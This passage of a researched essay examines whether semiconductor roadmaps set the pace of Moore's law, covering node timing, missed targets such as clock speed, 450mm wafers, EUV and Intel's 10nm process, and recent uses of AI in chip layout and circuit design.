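Something similar happened again after 2001. The planners still expected a return to three-year cycles, but Intel went on introducing a node about every two years. The table compares the dates in the 2001 roadmap with the years in which Intel first shipped a product on the node of the same name, as Flamm lists them:

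| Node | 2001 roadmap | Intel's first product |
|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 2004 | 2004 |
| 65 nm | 2007 | 2006 |
| 45 nm | 2010 | 2008 |
| 32 nm | 2013 | 2010 |
| 22 nm | 2016 | 2012 |

Intel was nominally four years ahead of the roadmap by the 22-nanometre node. Some of this lead came from labelling, since logic manufacturers' node names no longer matched the half-pitch that the roadmap used. But Intel was also introducing a new process every two years, while the roadmap expected one every three.

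The schedule could still have worked as a minimum pace. A company that knows all its rivals have read that 130 nanometres is due in 2002 will want to be ready by then, or earlier if it can. The roadmap would then speed up companies that might have been slow without holding back those that could go faster. Moore's remark about falling behind suggests such a minimum, and so does Flamm's comment in his slides that the international process would be "hard to slow down". The two failed forecasts of a slowdown fit this explanation, but they fit equally well with a schedule that had no effect.

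### What sped the industry up?

The case for the roadmap would be stronger if SEMATECH and the planners had caused the time between generations to fall from three years to two. SEMATECH certainly wanted this, and in 1992, after a change of chief executive and a reorganisation, it adopted a long-range plan that put new emphasis on shortening that time. Flamm describes the plan as a decision to change the industry's historical norm, and suggests two ways it might have worked. Coordination may have helped by getting all the pieces of a new process ready at the same time. Or the announcement alone may have been enough. When a large group of chip makers said they would need new equipment sooner, suppliers had good reason to believe them and start earlier.

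The roadmaps of 1992 and 1994, which SEMATECH helped to organise, still had a new node every three years, even though the consortium was trying to speed up the industry. If SEMATECH caused the speed-up, it did so at first through its research programmes and its dealings with suppliers, because the shared schedule did not adopt the faster pace until later.

The published schedule could have caused the speed-up only if it came first, and the industry has given two dates for when the speed-up began. The roadmaps originally dated it to 1995, but editions after 2004 put it in 1998. Flamm, writing in 2020, is persuaded by a 2008 paper by the economists Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel, which places it nearer the middle of the decade. If the speed-up began in 1995, the roadmap at the time still called for three-year cycles, so the published schedule can't have caused it. If it began in 1998, it came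 just after the first edition with a two-year step, as one would expect if the schedule had caused it.

Intel's own history makes the dating harder. The company had used DRAM to drive its manufacturing technology until it left that business in 1985 and put its research into designing processors. Its factories then fell behind. Flamm compared the first Intel processor on each node with the first use of the same node by DRAM makers:

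| Node | Intel's first processor | Years behind DRAM makers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 nm | 1989 | 2 |
| 800 nm | 1991 | 3 |
| 350 nm | 1995 | 1 |
| 250 nm | 1997 | 0 |

To catch up, Intel started adopting new nodes every two years while the rest of the industry took three. A follower can do this more easily than a leader because other firms have already shown that the node works and suppliers already sell the tools. Anyone who looked only at Intel's processors in the mid-1990s would have seen a two-year cycle, even if the most advanced factories had not sped up.

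The table also allows a rough estimate for the DRAM makers. If Intel was a year behind them at 350 nanometres in 1995 and level with them at 250 in 1997, the DRAM makers reached those nodes in about 1994 and 1997, still three years apart. That supports the later date, but only weakly, because the figures are rounded to whole years and the first use of a node is not the same as volume production.

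Catching up cannot explain why Intel kept to a cycle of roughly two years from 1997 until 2014, because in 1997 it had nobody left to catch up with. Intel also had more to gain from a fast shared schedule than most companies. If Moore and his associates set up the roadmaps because Intel depended on its suppliers, as *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* argues, then the roadmaps did affect the pace of progress, but by helping Intel get its suppliers to keep up with the speed it had chosen.

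Competition from Asia is the other main explanation for the speed-up. Korean companies had become major producers by the 1990s, and Taiwanese ones were growing quickly. Flamm wrote in 2004 that American chip makers were under pressure and that introducing new technology faster was a logical response. He thought it "far from clear" that SEMATECH and the roadmap were solely responsible. The Korean firms had no part in writing the roadmap until 1998, although they could read the American editions and bought equipment from many of the same suppliers. Demand also grew with an unprecedented boom in personal computer sales in the mid-1990s, and the larger market made it easier to pay for a new generation of technology early.

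Prices do not settle when new nodes began arriving faster. DRAM prices, adjusted for quality, fell by about 12 percent a year from 1991 to the end of 1995 and by 64 percent a year over the next three years. Prices of Intel's processors fell by 47 percent a year before the end of 1995 and by 62 percent a year afterwards. The timing fits an early speed-up, but the change in DRAM prices is much too large for a faster cycle to explain. Going from a three-year cycle to a two-year one should raise the annual fall in the cost of a DRAM component from about 30 percent to 41 percent. Even if designers had stopped chips growing from one generation to the next, the annual fall would be only 50 percent. Flamm concludes that much of the fall must have come from temporary causes, such as stronger competition and swings in demand. Those causes could have made prices fall faster after 1995 whether or not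 new nodes were arriving faster.

A more direct test of whether the industry sped up in the late 1990s is whether the number of bits per square millimetre of DRAM chip grew faster. Flamm's slides give the growth rates for the densest DRAM chips. Density grew by 37 percent a year from 1996 to 1999 and 40 percent a year from 2000 to 2004, compared with 42 percent a year from 1976 to 1994. Flamm comments that the period after 1995 looks most like the old pattern, with three years between nodes and the usual gains from better layouts.

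His own calculations allow another reading, though. Density would grow by 42 percent a year on a three-year cycle with the usual layout gains, and by 41 percent on a two-year cycle with no layout gains. The density figures could therefore mean that DRAM makers never sped up, or that they sped up just as engineers ran short of ways to pack memory cells more tightly. Flamm also doubts the data, because he did not know whether the chips in the sample came from the most advanced manufacturers. The figures for Intel's desktop processors fit a two-year cycle better.

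Intel sped up from the early 1990s, and the leading edge as a whole probably had too by the end of the decade. Catching up explains a good part of Intel's pace before 1997 and none of it afterwards. SEMATECH's influence is much harder to separate from that of Asian competition, because both grew during the same years and both would have led suppliers to expect earlier orders. They also affected each other. SEMATECH began working with foreign companies on larger wafers in 1995, and its example encouraged Japan to set up new research consortia, one of which Samsung joined.

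Flamm accepted in 2004 that it might be impossible to work out how much the coordination had contributed. By 2020 he was more confident, writing that explicit coordination had "apparently succeeded" in raising the pace for more than a decade. In the meantime he had consulted for SEMATECH, which gave him a close view of the process and perhaps a reason to think well of it.

### The growing cost of staying on the curve

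A target can hold the pace of progress steady only if companies are willing to spend more on research when progress gets harder. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) estimated how much more companies spent. The economists added up the research and development spending of semiconductor companies and equipment makers, then divided it by the wage of highly educated workers to get an "effective" number of researchers, the number that the money could have hired. They defined research productivity as the growth rate of chip density divided by this number.

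"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" found that keeping up the doubling of chip density took more than 18 times as many effective researchers in 2014 as in 1971. Research effort grew by about 7 percent a year over that period, doubling roughly every ten years. Since the paper treats the growth rate of density as constant, research productivity fell to about an eighteenth of its 1971 level.

The economists themselves think ideas became harder to find. The easy improvements came first, and each later doubling needed more people. The self-fulfilling account offers a reason why companies hired them. A company that has to meet a date to keep its customers will hire as many engineers as it takes, so the rate stays fixed and the budget grows. The two readings are compatible, since harder ideas could make each doubling more expensive while the shared schedule gave companies a reason to keep paying.

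But research budgets might have risen about as fast without a schedule, because the industry was growing quickly. Semiconductor manufacturing rose from 0.13 percent of US GDP in 1975 to 0.77 percent in 1997, according to Flamm's 2004 paper. Companies with much higher sales could afford much more research, and each new node was worth more to them because they could sell more chips made on it. In that case, it would be partly luck that research effort grew at about the rate needed to offset the increasing difficulty. Luck seems an unlikely explanation for a steady rate over four decades, although Mollick's history shows that the rate was less steady than it looks.

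This measure includes spending on product design, which can grow without bringing the next node any closer. And because the calculation treats the 18-fold increase over four decades as growth at a constant rate, it can't show when spending rose. If companies were spending whatever the schedule required, their research budgets should have jumped when the cycle went from three years to two, the one period in which the pace may have changed. Spending on process development should also have risen before the larger market brought in the money to pay for it.

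## What happened when the industry missed its targets?

Chip makers mostly beat the roadmap's dates for new nodes until the early 2000s, which makes it hard to tell whether the dates mattered. The targets they missed are more informative. Processor clock speeds stopped rising, the industry never adopted the larger wafers it had planned, a new kind of lithography arrived about 15 years late, and Intel's two-year cycle ended in 2014. Everyone concerned knew these targets well, and companies spent billions of dollars trying to meet some of them.

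### Clock speed

A processor's clock is a regular signal that starts each step of its work, so a 2-gigahertz processor takes two billion steps a second. Until 2000, the roadmap's planners modelled clock speed as doubling with every node, or growing 41 percent a year on a two-year cycle. About half of that growth came from faster transistors. The rest came from designers dividing the work into smaller steps that each took less time.

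In *The ITRS Design Technology and System Drivers Roadmap*, Kahng gives an insider's account of how the planners then lowered the target for clock speed. By 2001 the steps were about as short as they could usefully be, so the planners cut the growth rate to 17 percent a year, the rate at which transistors were getting faster. They cut it again in 2007, to 8 percent, and in 2013 Kahng thought 4 percent likely from then on. Over ten years, clock speed would rise almost fivefold at 17 percent a year, but only by about half at 4 percent.

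Actual processors did worse than any of them. Processor makers were reaching 2.1 gigahertz in 2001, the 1999 edition's target for that year, according to Design & Reuse's *Processor technology pace may slightly accelerate in 2001 technology roadmap*. Growth of 17 percent a year would have raised clock speeds to nearly 14 gigahertz by 2013. But they stalled around 2004, and Flamm reports that Intel shipped no processor above 4 gigahertz for more than a decade afterwards.

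The cause was heat. A transistor uses energy each time it switches, and its power use follows a simple rule:

switching power ∝ capacitance × voltage² × clock speed

Capacitance here is the charge the circuit has to move for each volt. Dennard's scaling rules kept the heat per unit of area constant only because voltage fell along with a transistor's dimensions. When engineers divide both by 1.4, capacitance falls by the same factor, the square of the voltage halves, and the clock can run 1.4 times faster, so each transistor uses half the power in half the area. If the voltage stays the same, each transistor uses as much power as before in half the area, and the heat per square millimetre doubles.

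From the early 2000s, engineers could no longer cut the voltage much because of leakage, the current that flows through a transistor when it is supposed to be off. To run a chip at a lower voltage without slowing it down, engineers also have to lower the threshold voltage at which its transistors turn on, and this increases leakage exponentially. That relationship depends on temperature and basic physical constants, so better manufacturing cannot remove it.

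In *Semiconductor Crises and Roadmaps Rescues*, Gargini (2023), a former Intel strategist who chairs the present-day roadmap, dates the end of rising clock speeds to Intel's Prescott processor, which reached the practical limit of 115 to 130 watts. He adds that engineers had predicted such a limit as early as 1989. Companies could still build faster processors for customers who would pay for cooling, as IBM did with a 5.5 gigahertz mainframe processor it sold in 2012, but industry targets could not change the physical limit for ordinary computers.

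The planners knew that their revised target was too high. By 2007 clock speeds were visibly flattening, but according to Kahng the planners feared that forecasting no growth would stall work on transistors and circuits that other products needed. They kept the 8 percent target, and to reconcile it with the power figures they assumed that designers would somehow reduce switching activity by 5 percent a year, an assumption Kahng calls "magic". This is one of the clearest cases of planners using a number as an incentive instead of a forecast, but it had no visible effect on clock speeds.

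Manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors, called cores, on one chip. This helps only when software can divide its work among them. By Amdahl's law, if a share *p* of a task can be divided among *n* cores, the task runs faster by a factor of 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*). With 90 percent of the work divisible, eight cores give a speed-up of 4.7, and the speed-up cannot exceed 10 however many cores are added. Flamm found that the scores of Intel desktop processors on standard single-program tests rose by about 60 percent a year in the late 1990s but by 17 to 25 percent a year from 2005 to 2016, although the number of transistors was still growing.

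The roadmap seems to have helped more with a different leak. The insulating layer under a transistor's control terminal was getting so thin that current passed through it, and if the trend had continued, its thickness would have reached zero by about 2005. Gargini says that Gordon Moore started asking in 1991 what the industry would do about this, but that nobody acted until the international roadmap described the problem in 1998. Governments then funded research, and IMEC, a Belgian institute, built prototypes after SEMATECH had declined to. New insulating materials went into production in 2007. Gargini is not neutral about the roadmap, and Intel would have had to solve the problem anyway. But in this case researchers were able to find a solution, and they knew from the shared plan when the industry would need it.

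### Larger wafers

Larger wafers lower the cost of processing each square centimetre of silicon, because many steps in a fab cost about the same per wafer whatever its size. A wafer 450 millimetres across has 2.25 times the area of one 300 millimetres across. Earlier increases in wafer size had periodically "reset" the cost per square centimetre, which otherwise rose with each node. Flamm notes that in 2005 Intel expected the next reset at the 22-nanometre node. Intel reached that node in 2012, still using 300-millimetre wafers.

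By then Intel's processing cost per unit of area had nearly doubled since the last reset, in 2002, and by 2014 it was two and a half times the 2002 level. Larger wafers that cut costs by a quarter, for example, would have cancelled about four years of increases at the usual rate of roughly 7 percent a year. Shrinking transistors still made each one cheaper, but without a reset, rising processing costs offset more of the savings.

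In *Intel, Samsung, TSMC Reach Agreement for 450mm Wafer Manufacturing Transition* (2008), the three largest chip makers presented the move to 450-millimetre wafers as a way to keep costs reasonable for the whole industry, and aimed to start pilot production in 2012. ABC News' *Industry Ready for 450mm Wafers, Exec Says* reported that other companies were resisting because they were content with 300-millimetre wafers and the change would cost the industry billions.

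Design & Reuse's *Is 450mm A Dead Duck?* put the cost of moving to 450-millimetre wafers at $25 billion to $30 billion. Much of it would have fallen on equipment makers, who had to redesign almost every machine in a fab and had already paid for the change to 300 millimetres. Their trade association complained that chip makers were not contributing much to suppliers' research. The suppliers also had little to gain, since a fab that processes more silicon per machine can buy fewer machines. The Dutch company ASML, the main maker of lithography machines, pointed out that its machines print a wafer one small field at a time, so a larger wafer takes proportionally longer. Larger wafers would therefore have done little to reduce the cost of lithography, which the 1992 planners had put at 35 percent of processing cost.

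Not all chip makers stood to gain either. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Shang-Yi Chiang* (2022), Chiang, the former head of research at TSMC, the largest foundry, calls larger wafers a game in which big companies squeeze out small ones. Once suppliers put their newest technology only into machines for the larger size, a company too small to fill such a fab has to drop out. Gargini's account of the previous increase in wafer size supports this. He recalls that it raised the cost of a new fab from under $1 billion to $2–3 billion, and that companies with sales of around $1 billion then turned to foundries.

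TSMC had promoted 300-millimetre wafers when its rivals were smaller. By 2013 its only competitors at the leading edge were Intel and Samsung, both larger. Chiang told TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, that the company had 6,000 research engineers and Intel perhaps 8,000. If work on the new wafers occupied 3,000 engineers at each company, TSMC would have 3,000 left to develop new nodes and Intel would have 5,000. The founder agreed after consulting equipment makers and holding at least ten internal meetings.

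That July, ASML booked a private room at a trade show in San Francisco for Intel, Samsung and TSMC. Intel's manufacturing chief asked everyone to contribute to the new 450-millimeter wafers. Samsung's representatives said nothing, and Chiang replied that TSMC's priority was advanced technology. According to Chiang, Intel announced the same priority the next day, and that was the end of the 450-millimeter wafer.

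The 450mm effort took longer than that to end. Six months later, *The State of 450mm Wafers. And Intel Gossip* (McLellan, 2014) reported that the companies' joint research consortium still planned for volume production in 2018 or 2019. SemiWiki mentions other reported reasons for Intel's retreat in 2014, including underused factories and an empty new fab building. The consortium wound down at the end of 2016 (McGrath, 2017, *No Sign of 450mm on the Horizon*). Still, Chiang's story explains why TSMC withdrew, and without TSMC the others could not give suppliers enough orders to justify the expense.

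Coordination on the new wafer size failed because the companies disagreed about whether the target was worth reaching. A new node helps every company that can afford it, but a new wafer size changes which companies can afford the next node. TSMC realised that it might be the small company this time. Interest in the target surged when TSMC showed investors a timetable for the new wafers and collapsed when TSMC changed its mind, as one would expect if firms were mainly planning around each other.

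### Extreme-ultraviolet lithography

A lithography machine cannot easily print lines much finer than the wavelength of its light. From the 1990s the industry's most advanced machines used deep ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Researchers in Japan and the US began working on it in the 1980s.

*Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) collects the dates by which people expected extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography to be ready. In the 1990s, the roadmap's planners wanted a new kind of lithography ready for volume production by 2005. A consortium that Intel led from 1997 aimed to have an EUV machine "on the floor in 2004". By the mid-2000s, ASML and its Japanese rivals, Nikon and Canon, were promising customers production machines by 2009. ASML shipped its first production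 system in 2013, and the first products containing chips made with EUV went on sale in 2019. In the late 1990s, people expected EUV at the 65-nanometre node, around 2005 or 2006 (Nanowerk, 2014), but it arrived on nodes that foundries called 7 nanometres.

The hardest problem was making enough light. Air and glass both absorb EUV, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses, and each mirror absorbs part of the light. A laser hits 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, each 30 micrometres across, and turns them into a plasma that emits EUV. The resist on the wafer needs a certain amount of energy per unit of area, so a weak source takes longer to expose it. The first prototype, in 2006, took more than 21 hours to expose one wafer, according to *Extreme UV Keeps Pace with Moores Law*.

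In 2013 the light sources produced 40 to 55 watts, partly because of an improvement described in Laser Focus World's *EUV lithography has yet to find its way into the fab*. A weak first laser pulse spread each tin droplet to 100 micrometres, the width of the main beam, so the tin absorbed more of the main pulse. But *EUV, 7nm Road Maps Detailed* (Merritt, 2018) reported that a machine needed about 250 watts to process 125 wafers an hour. If speed is roughly proportional to power, the 2013 sources could process about 25 wafers an hour. Each machine cost $120 million by 2010, so at that speed a chip maker would have lost money on every wafer.

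The industry kept reaching new nodes because engineers found ways to print finer lines with the old deep ultraviolet light. They put water between the lens and the wafer, which sharpens the image, and split one dense layer into several coarser patterns printed one after another. The extra patterning costs more. VerWey cites ASML's estimate that a chip at the 7-nanometre generation takes 34 lithography steps with deep ultraviolet and nine with EUV. The old method's success also made EUV less urgent, which probably delayed it further.

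EUV was about 15 years late because nobody could build a bright enough light source. Money and coordination did not fail as they had over wafers, since the companies wanted EUV, knew when they needed it and paid for it. Intel and its partners committed $250 million to US national laboratories in 1997, after the government stopped funding its own programme. The US defence research agency DARPA spent about $1 billion on advanced lithography over 14 years. In 2012, when ASML was short of cash, Intel put in $4 billion and Samsung and TSMC $1 billion each, in return for shares. Politics did some harm, since the US government would not let the consortium license its technology to Japanese suppliers, and the consortium's former head thought this had prevented healthy competition.

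The industry eventually overcame this limit, unlike the one on clock speed. No law of nature ruled out a 250-watt source. The target date was a guess about how long a series of inventions would take, and the companies' agreement on it did not make it more reliable.

### Intel's 10-nanometre process

Intel had introduced a node about every two years since the 1990s. It shipped 14-nanometre processors in 2014 and at first expected 10-nanometre ones about two years later. It dropped the "tick-tock" schedule in its 2016 annual report. According to Flamm, the date for its next 10-nanometre processors later slipped to late 2019 at the earliest, five years after the previous node.

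Intel's management told investors in 2018 that the company had set too ambitious a target. It was trying to fit 2.7 times as many transistors into the same area, instead of the usual two times, without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, by printing some layers many times. Too many of the chips had defects. The late arrival of EUV therefore contributed to the delay but cannot explain all of it, because TSMC also reached its 7-nanometre generation with the older deep ultraviolet light.

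A general physical limit can't explain it either, for the same reason. Intel was not short of money, and it was no longer waiting for a shared plan. The problem was Intel's own failure to carry out an ambitious design. Chiang, who competed with Intel for years, describes it as the company most willing to take big technical risks, while TSMC would usually wait and adopt an innovation one generation later. Until then, Intel's approach had given it the better transistors at every node.

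The miss also offers evidence about why companies kept to the schedule. Intel had publicly promised to meet its two-year target and knew what it would lose by falling behind, yet it still missed, so the target alone was not enough to hold the pace. Other companies did not wait for Intel. TSMC was making what it called 10-nanometre chips for Apple in 2017, although Flamm reports a common view that these were only half a generation ahead of Intel's 14-nanometre ones. By 2022 even Chiang, who thought the press had declared TSMC the leader too early, said that Intel was a little behind. This fits Mollick's explanation for the steady curve of earlier decades, that some company would always be on time, better than it fits the idea that the target itself kept companies on schedule.

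### The end of the international roadmap

Signs of slowing had appeared in the roadmap before Intel's delay. In *The ITRS MPU and SOC System Drivers*, Chan, Kahng and colleagues compared the roadmap's density model with measurements of real chips for the 2013 edition. They found that each node since 2008 had multiplied transistor density by only about 1.6 instead of 2. Intel's 38 percent cut in area per transistor also gives a factor of 1.6. The planners had expected a half-pitch of 27 nanometres in 2013 but reset it to 40, which put the schedule back by a whole node.

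A public roadmap had also become less useful to the companies that were still shrinking transistors. In the 1990s many chip makers bought from many suppliers, and no company could tell all the others what it would need. By 2013 TSMC counted two rivals at the leading edge, and only ASML was still developing EUV machines. A handful of people in one room largely decided the fate of the 450-millimetre wafer. Companies such as Apple and Qualcomm designed their own chips and chose whichever manufacturing suited the product. Gargini writes that after 2011 some people felt the industry no longer needed the ITRS.

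Accounts differ on when the roadmap ended. The planners published full editions for 2013, which Chan and colleagues worked on, and for 2015, under the name ITRS 2.0. Flamm, however, says that the last official roadmap was an incomplete one from 2012, and that Intel and others reportedly withdrew around that time. The publishing cycle may explain part of the confusion, since the planners made only updates in even years and never meant the 2012 document to be complete. Flamm's date is wrong for the series, but it may well mark when the largest chip makers stopped taking full part.

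The last edition also took a different approach. *ITRS 2.0*, a paper that introduced it, argues that a method built on doubling density at each node could no longer describe how the industry was developing. The planners now started with what data centres, phones and connected devices would need and worked back to the chips.

The engineers' association IEEE took over in 2016 with the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, and many of the old working groups continued under it. Gargini lists committee members from the US, Europe and Japan in 2023, but none from Taiwan or Korea, home to TSMC and Samsung, two of the three companies at the leading edge. The new roadmap is a useful reference for researchers and governments, but without members from those countries it seems unlikely to coordinate the leading edge as the ITRS did.

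The industry also tried to plan beyond the silicon transistor, with less success. Khan (2017), in *Scaling Moore's Wall*, studied a research programme that chip makers and US government agencies set up to find a replacement. The programme had not produced one after more than a decade.

### The pace and cost of new nodes today

Node names now give little idea of the pace of miniaturisation. In 2021 Intel renamed an improved version of its 10-nanometre process "Intel 7" without changing the size of its features. Gargini still uses the 1994 definition, based on half-pitch, and finds that the most advanced chips of 2023 were at about the 12-nanometre node, though companies sold them as 3-nanometre. Gargini expected 10 nanometres in 2025 and 8 around the end of the decade. Going from 12 to 8 would cut the half-pitch by a third in six or seven years, slightly more than one traditional node.

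The companies are faster when measured by their own process names. TSMC began volume production of its 5-nanometre generation in 2020, 3-nanometre at the end of 2022 and 2-nanometre at the end of 2025, so its cycle has lengthened from about two and a half years to three. In 2025 it scheduled the next full generation for 2028. Samsung also took about three years to go from 3 to 2 nanometres, and has postponed its 1.4-nanometre process from 2027 to 2029. Intel released several processes in quick succession after 2021 to catch up, and reached volume production of the latest, 18A, in 2025. Its recent pace is therefore a poor guide to progress at the leading edge, as it was in the early 1990s, when Intel was also catching up.

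Each generation also brings a smaller gain in density. TSMC advertises that a typical chip on its 2-nanometre process is at least 15 percent denser than one on an improved version of its 3-nanometre process. A new node traditionally doubled density. Much of the recent gain comes from changing the shape of transistors and packing them more tightly, because lines are no longer getting much finer.

It is less certain that transistors are still getting cheaper. With 15 percent more transistors in the same area, the cost of each one falls only if processing that area costs less than 15 percent more, and TSMC does not publish its wafer prices. Flamm reports that much earlier, at the 20-nanometre node, several companies without fabs, including Nvidia and Qualcomm, complained that their costs were no longer falling as they used to. In 2015 Samsung's head of foundry marketing said that the cost per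 transistor had risen at 14 nanometres and would keep rising. Intel, however, claimed that its own cost per transistor fell by 22 percent a year between its 22- and 14-nanometre nodes.

Memory prices also stopped falling quickly. The dollar price of Korean DRAM exports fell by 38 percent a year from 2005 to 2011, then rose by 2 percent a year until 2016. By then three companies sold nearly all DRAM, so weaker competition may explain part of the change.

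The cost of designing a chip has risen more clearly. Flamm cites an estimate that an advanced design cost under $30 million on the 90-nanometre node in 2004 and $270 million on the 14- and 16-nanometre nodes ten years later. Spread over 100 million phones, the later figure is less than $3 a chip, but spread over a million it is $270. Nvidia and AMD skipped the 20-nanometre node and kept their graphics chips on the previous one for five years. A new node used to be cheaper for almost everyone, so nearly the whole industry had a reason to want it on time, but now a company may do better to wait.

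## Where does the time in a new chip generation go, and what has AI shortened?

Chip designers and process developers both spend years on a new generation. Designers do nearly all their work on computers until tape-out, while process developers repeatedly have to wait for machines, buildings and test wafers. So far AI has sped up design much more than process development, which limits its effect on the node cycle.

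### Developing a new process

Work on a new process starts with research on materials and transistor shapes, often before anyone knows which node will use them. The new insulating layers took nine years to get from the roadmap's warning to production, and EUV lithography took more than 30 years to get from first research to products on sale. Laboratories do this research for several future nodes at once, so a nine-year project delays a node only if it isn't finished in time for that node.

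Equipment makers turn the research into machines and usually deliver trial versions two to three years before production. The chip maker installs them on a pilot line, a small production line where engineers combine hundreds of separate steps into one process. A step that works by itself can fail in the combined process, for example when heat from a later step damages an earlier layer. The roadmap allowed four years for the gigabit DRAM to go from first samples to volume production.

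A fab takes about two years to build. VerWey's *No Permits, No Fabs* (2021) found that fabs built around the world between 1990 and 2020 took an average of 682 days from the start of construction to production. Chip makers can build while their engineers are still developing the process, so construction need not lengthen the cycle, but they must commit the money before they know the process works. Estimates reproduced in Shape of Code's *Moore's law was a socially constructed project* put the investment at $16,746 for each wafer a 5-nanometre fab can process in a year, up from $4,649 at 90 nanometres. A 5-nanometre fab that processes 20,000 wafers a month would therefore cost about $4 billion.

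Improving yield is the hardest part to speed up. According to the Semiconductor Industry Association in 2021, a wafer takes about 12 weeks on average to go through a fab, and 14 to 20 weeks on an advanced process. Engineers who change an early step may therefore wait months to see the effect on finished chips. They run many experiments in parallel, and they get some answers sooner by processing only the layers they are studying. But if each experiment depends on the result of the previous one and a full run takes 16 weeks, they can do only about three a year. More or cheaper research labour cannot shorten this wait, which makes it part of the node cycle's irreducible time, but better research could reduce the number of runs.

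### Designing a chip for an existing process

A chip project starts with a specification of what the chip must do, how fast it must do it, and how much power it may use. Logic designers then describe the circuits in a hardware description language, which looks like program code but defines parts and connections. In verification, other engineers simulate the design to check that it behaves as specified. Layout engineers use software to turn the code into standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits, and then to place and wire them.

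These steps overlap a good deal. Verification engineers start as soon as the first blocks exist and carry on until tape-out, and layout engineers try out early versions of the logic to find problems with timing. After tape-out, each step has to wait for a physical object from the one before:

| Step | Time | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Specification, logic design, verification and layout | 18 to 36 months together | Steps largely overlap |
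| Mask making | A few weeks | Waits for the finished layout |
| Wafer processing | 12 to 20 weeks | Waits for the first masks |
| Packaging and testing | About 6 weeks | Waits for finished wafers |
| Qualification and first volume | Several months | Waits for working chips |

The design time is the range for commercial chips in Tom's Hardware's *AI agent designs a complete RISC-V CPU from a 219-word spec sheet*. *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* (Shilov, 2026) gives a narrower range of 18 to 24 months for a custom chip. The times for wafer processing, packaging and testing come from the Semiconductor Industry Association.

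On an advanced process, designers wait 20 to 26 weeks after the masks are ready before they have chips to test. If those chips contain a serious mistake, the designers have to correct the layout, order new masks and wait again. One such mistake can delay a chip by about half a year, which is why companies put so much work into verification.

Chip design has been automated before. At first, engineers drew circuits by hand, so a chip with twice as many transistors needed about twice as many engineers. Shape of Code argues that without the design software that arrived in the 1980s, chips would have stopped growing at about 150,000 transistors. Horowitz recalls in *Life Post Moore's Law* that no professional chip designer would have used the early tools for placing and wiring cells, because the results were too poor. But the chips these tools produced were much better than the circuit boards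 other engineers were building, and within ten years the tools had helped create fabless companies. Later versions replaced most custom design.

This made designers far more productive, probably by more than anything AI has yet achieved. New nodes still arrived about every three years until the 1990s, because better design software let companies fill each new node with useful circuits but did not make the next node arrive sooner.

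### Google's layout method and its critics

The best-known use of AI in layout is AlphaChip, which Google developed for its own AI chips, the Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). A neural network places a chip's large blocks, such as its memories, on a grid one at a time, and simpler software then fills in the small cells. The network receives a score based on the estimated length and crowding of the wires, and over many attempts it learns to place blocks in ways that score well.

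In *A Graph Placement Methodology for Fast Chip Design*, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network on earlier chip layouts before giving it new chips to lay out. They reported that it then produced placements in under six hours that matched or beat those of human experts, who needed months.

The dispute is mostly about whether AlphaChip beats other software. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues rebuilt the method for *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023) and compared it with a commercial tool and with simulated annealing. Simulated annealing, which dates from the 1980s, makes random changes to a layout and gradually becomes less likely to accept those that make it worse. Both alternatives usually did better than the rebuilt AlphaChip. The critics also found that AlphaChip had used starting positions for the cells that came from commercial software.

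Google's team replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) that the critics had skipped the training on earlier layouts, used much less computing power and stopped the remaining training too soon. The first objection is serious because learning from earlier chips was the method's main idea. But outsiders cannot repeat Google's own comparison, because its TPU designs are confidential. *Nature*, which had published the original paper, investigated and let it stand with an addendum.

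The dispute matters less for the schedule than for the science. Placing large blocks is only one part of layout, and other engineers are verifying the logic at the same time. If verification delays tape-out, AlphaChip could save months of placement work without the chip arriving any earlier. The criticism has not deterred investors. The Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), in *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), reports that Ricursive, a start-up founded by the AlphaChip team, reached a valuation of $4 billion in its first major funding round.

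### Smaller circuits on the same node

AI has also improved the circuits themselves. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) uses language models to propose changes to a program, tests each version automatically and builds on the best ones. Given the code for an arithmetic circuit in a TPU, it removed some bits that the circuit did not need. Google checked that the new version gave the same results and included it in an upcoming TPU. The gain was small because Google's conventional design software independently found the same improvement later in the design process.

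OpenAI has reported larger gains on Jalapeño, its first in-house chip, which is designed for inference (running trained AI models). *Advancing Chip Design with OpenAI Models* (November 2026) describes how OpenAI's models improved the chip's arithmetic. *AI开始优化自己的“大脑”* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), summarises the figures. One redesigned multiplier took up about 15 percent less cell area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. A redesigned adder was also about 15 percent smaller but no faster. OpenAI estimates that AI's changes reduced the cell area of the chip's vector units by about 13 percent and of its matrix units by about 10 percent, and tests on finished chips confirmed the improvements.

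These reductions in the vector and matrix units are about as large as the gain from a new node today. TSMC advertises a 15 percent gain in density for its 2-nanometre process, which should reduce the area of the same circuits by about 13 percent (1 − 1/1.15). OpenAI shrank its vector units by a similar amount without a new process. But TSMC's figure is for a typical whole chip, while OpenAI's reductions apply only to those units. If the vector and matrix units together made up half of Jalapeño's area, for example, the whole chip would be only 5 to 6.5 percent smaller.

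Redesigning a chip to remove waste is a return to what Moore called "cleverness". Designers can use it to make a chip cheaper or more capable without waiting for a new node, and it may matter more as new nodes bring smaller gains. Nobody knows how often they can repeat it, though, because each redesign leaves less waste for the next one to remove.

OpenAI also worked with the chip designer AMD on parts of AMD's main graphics processor, which engineers had already optimised heavily. According to 凤凰网, the models rewrote the logic code and improved a combined measure of power, speed and area by up to 14 percent. OpenAI says this took under five months and would normally take about a year. AMD put some of the changes into a recently taped-out chip and is saving others for later versions. The improvement on a future AMD processor of a different type was below 10 percent.

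The AMD result is a gain in both speed and quality, but AMD's chips did not necessarily reach tape-out seven months early. A company with a fixed release date would use the time saved to improve the circuit in the same product.

### Agents that design whole chips

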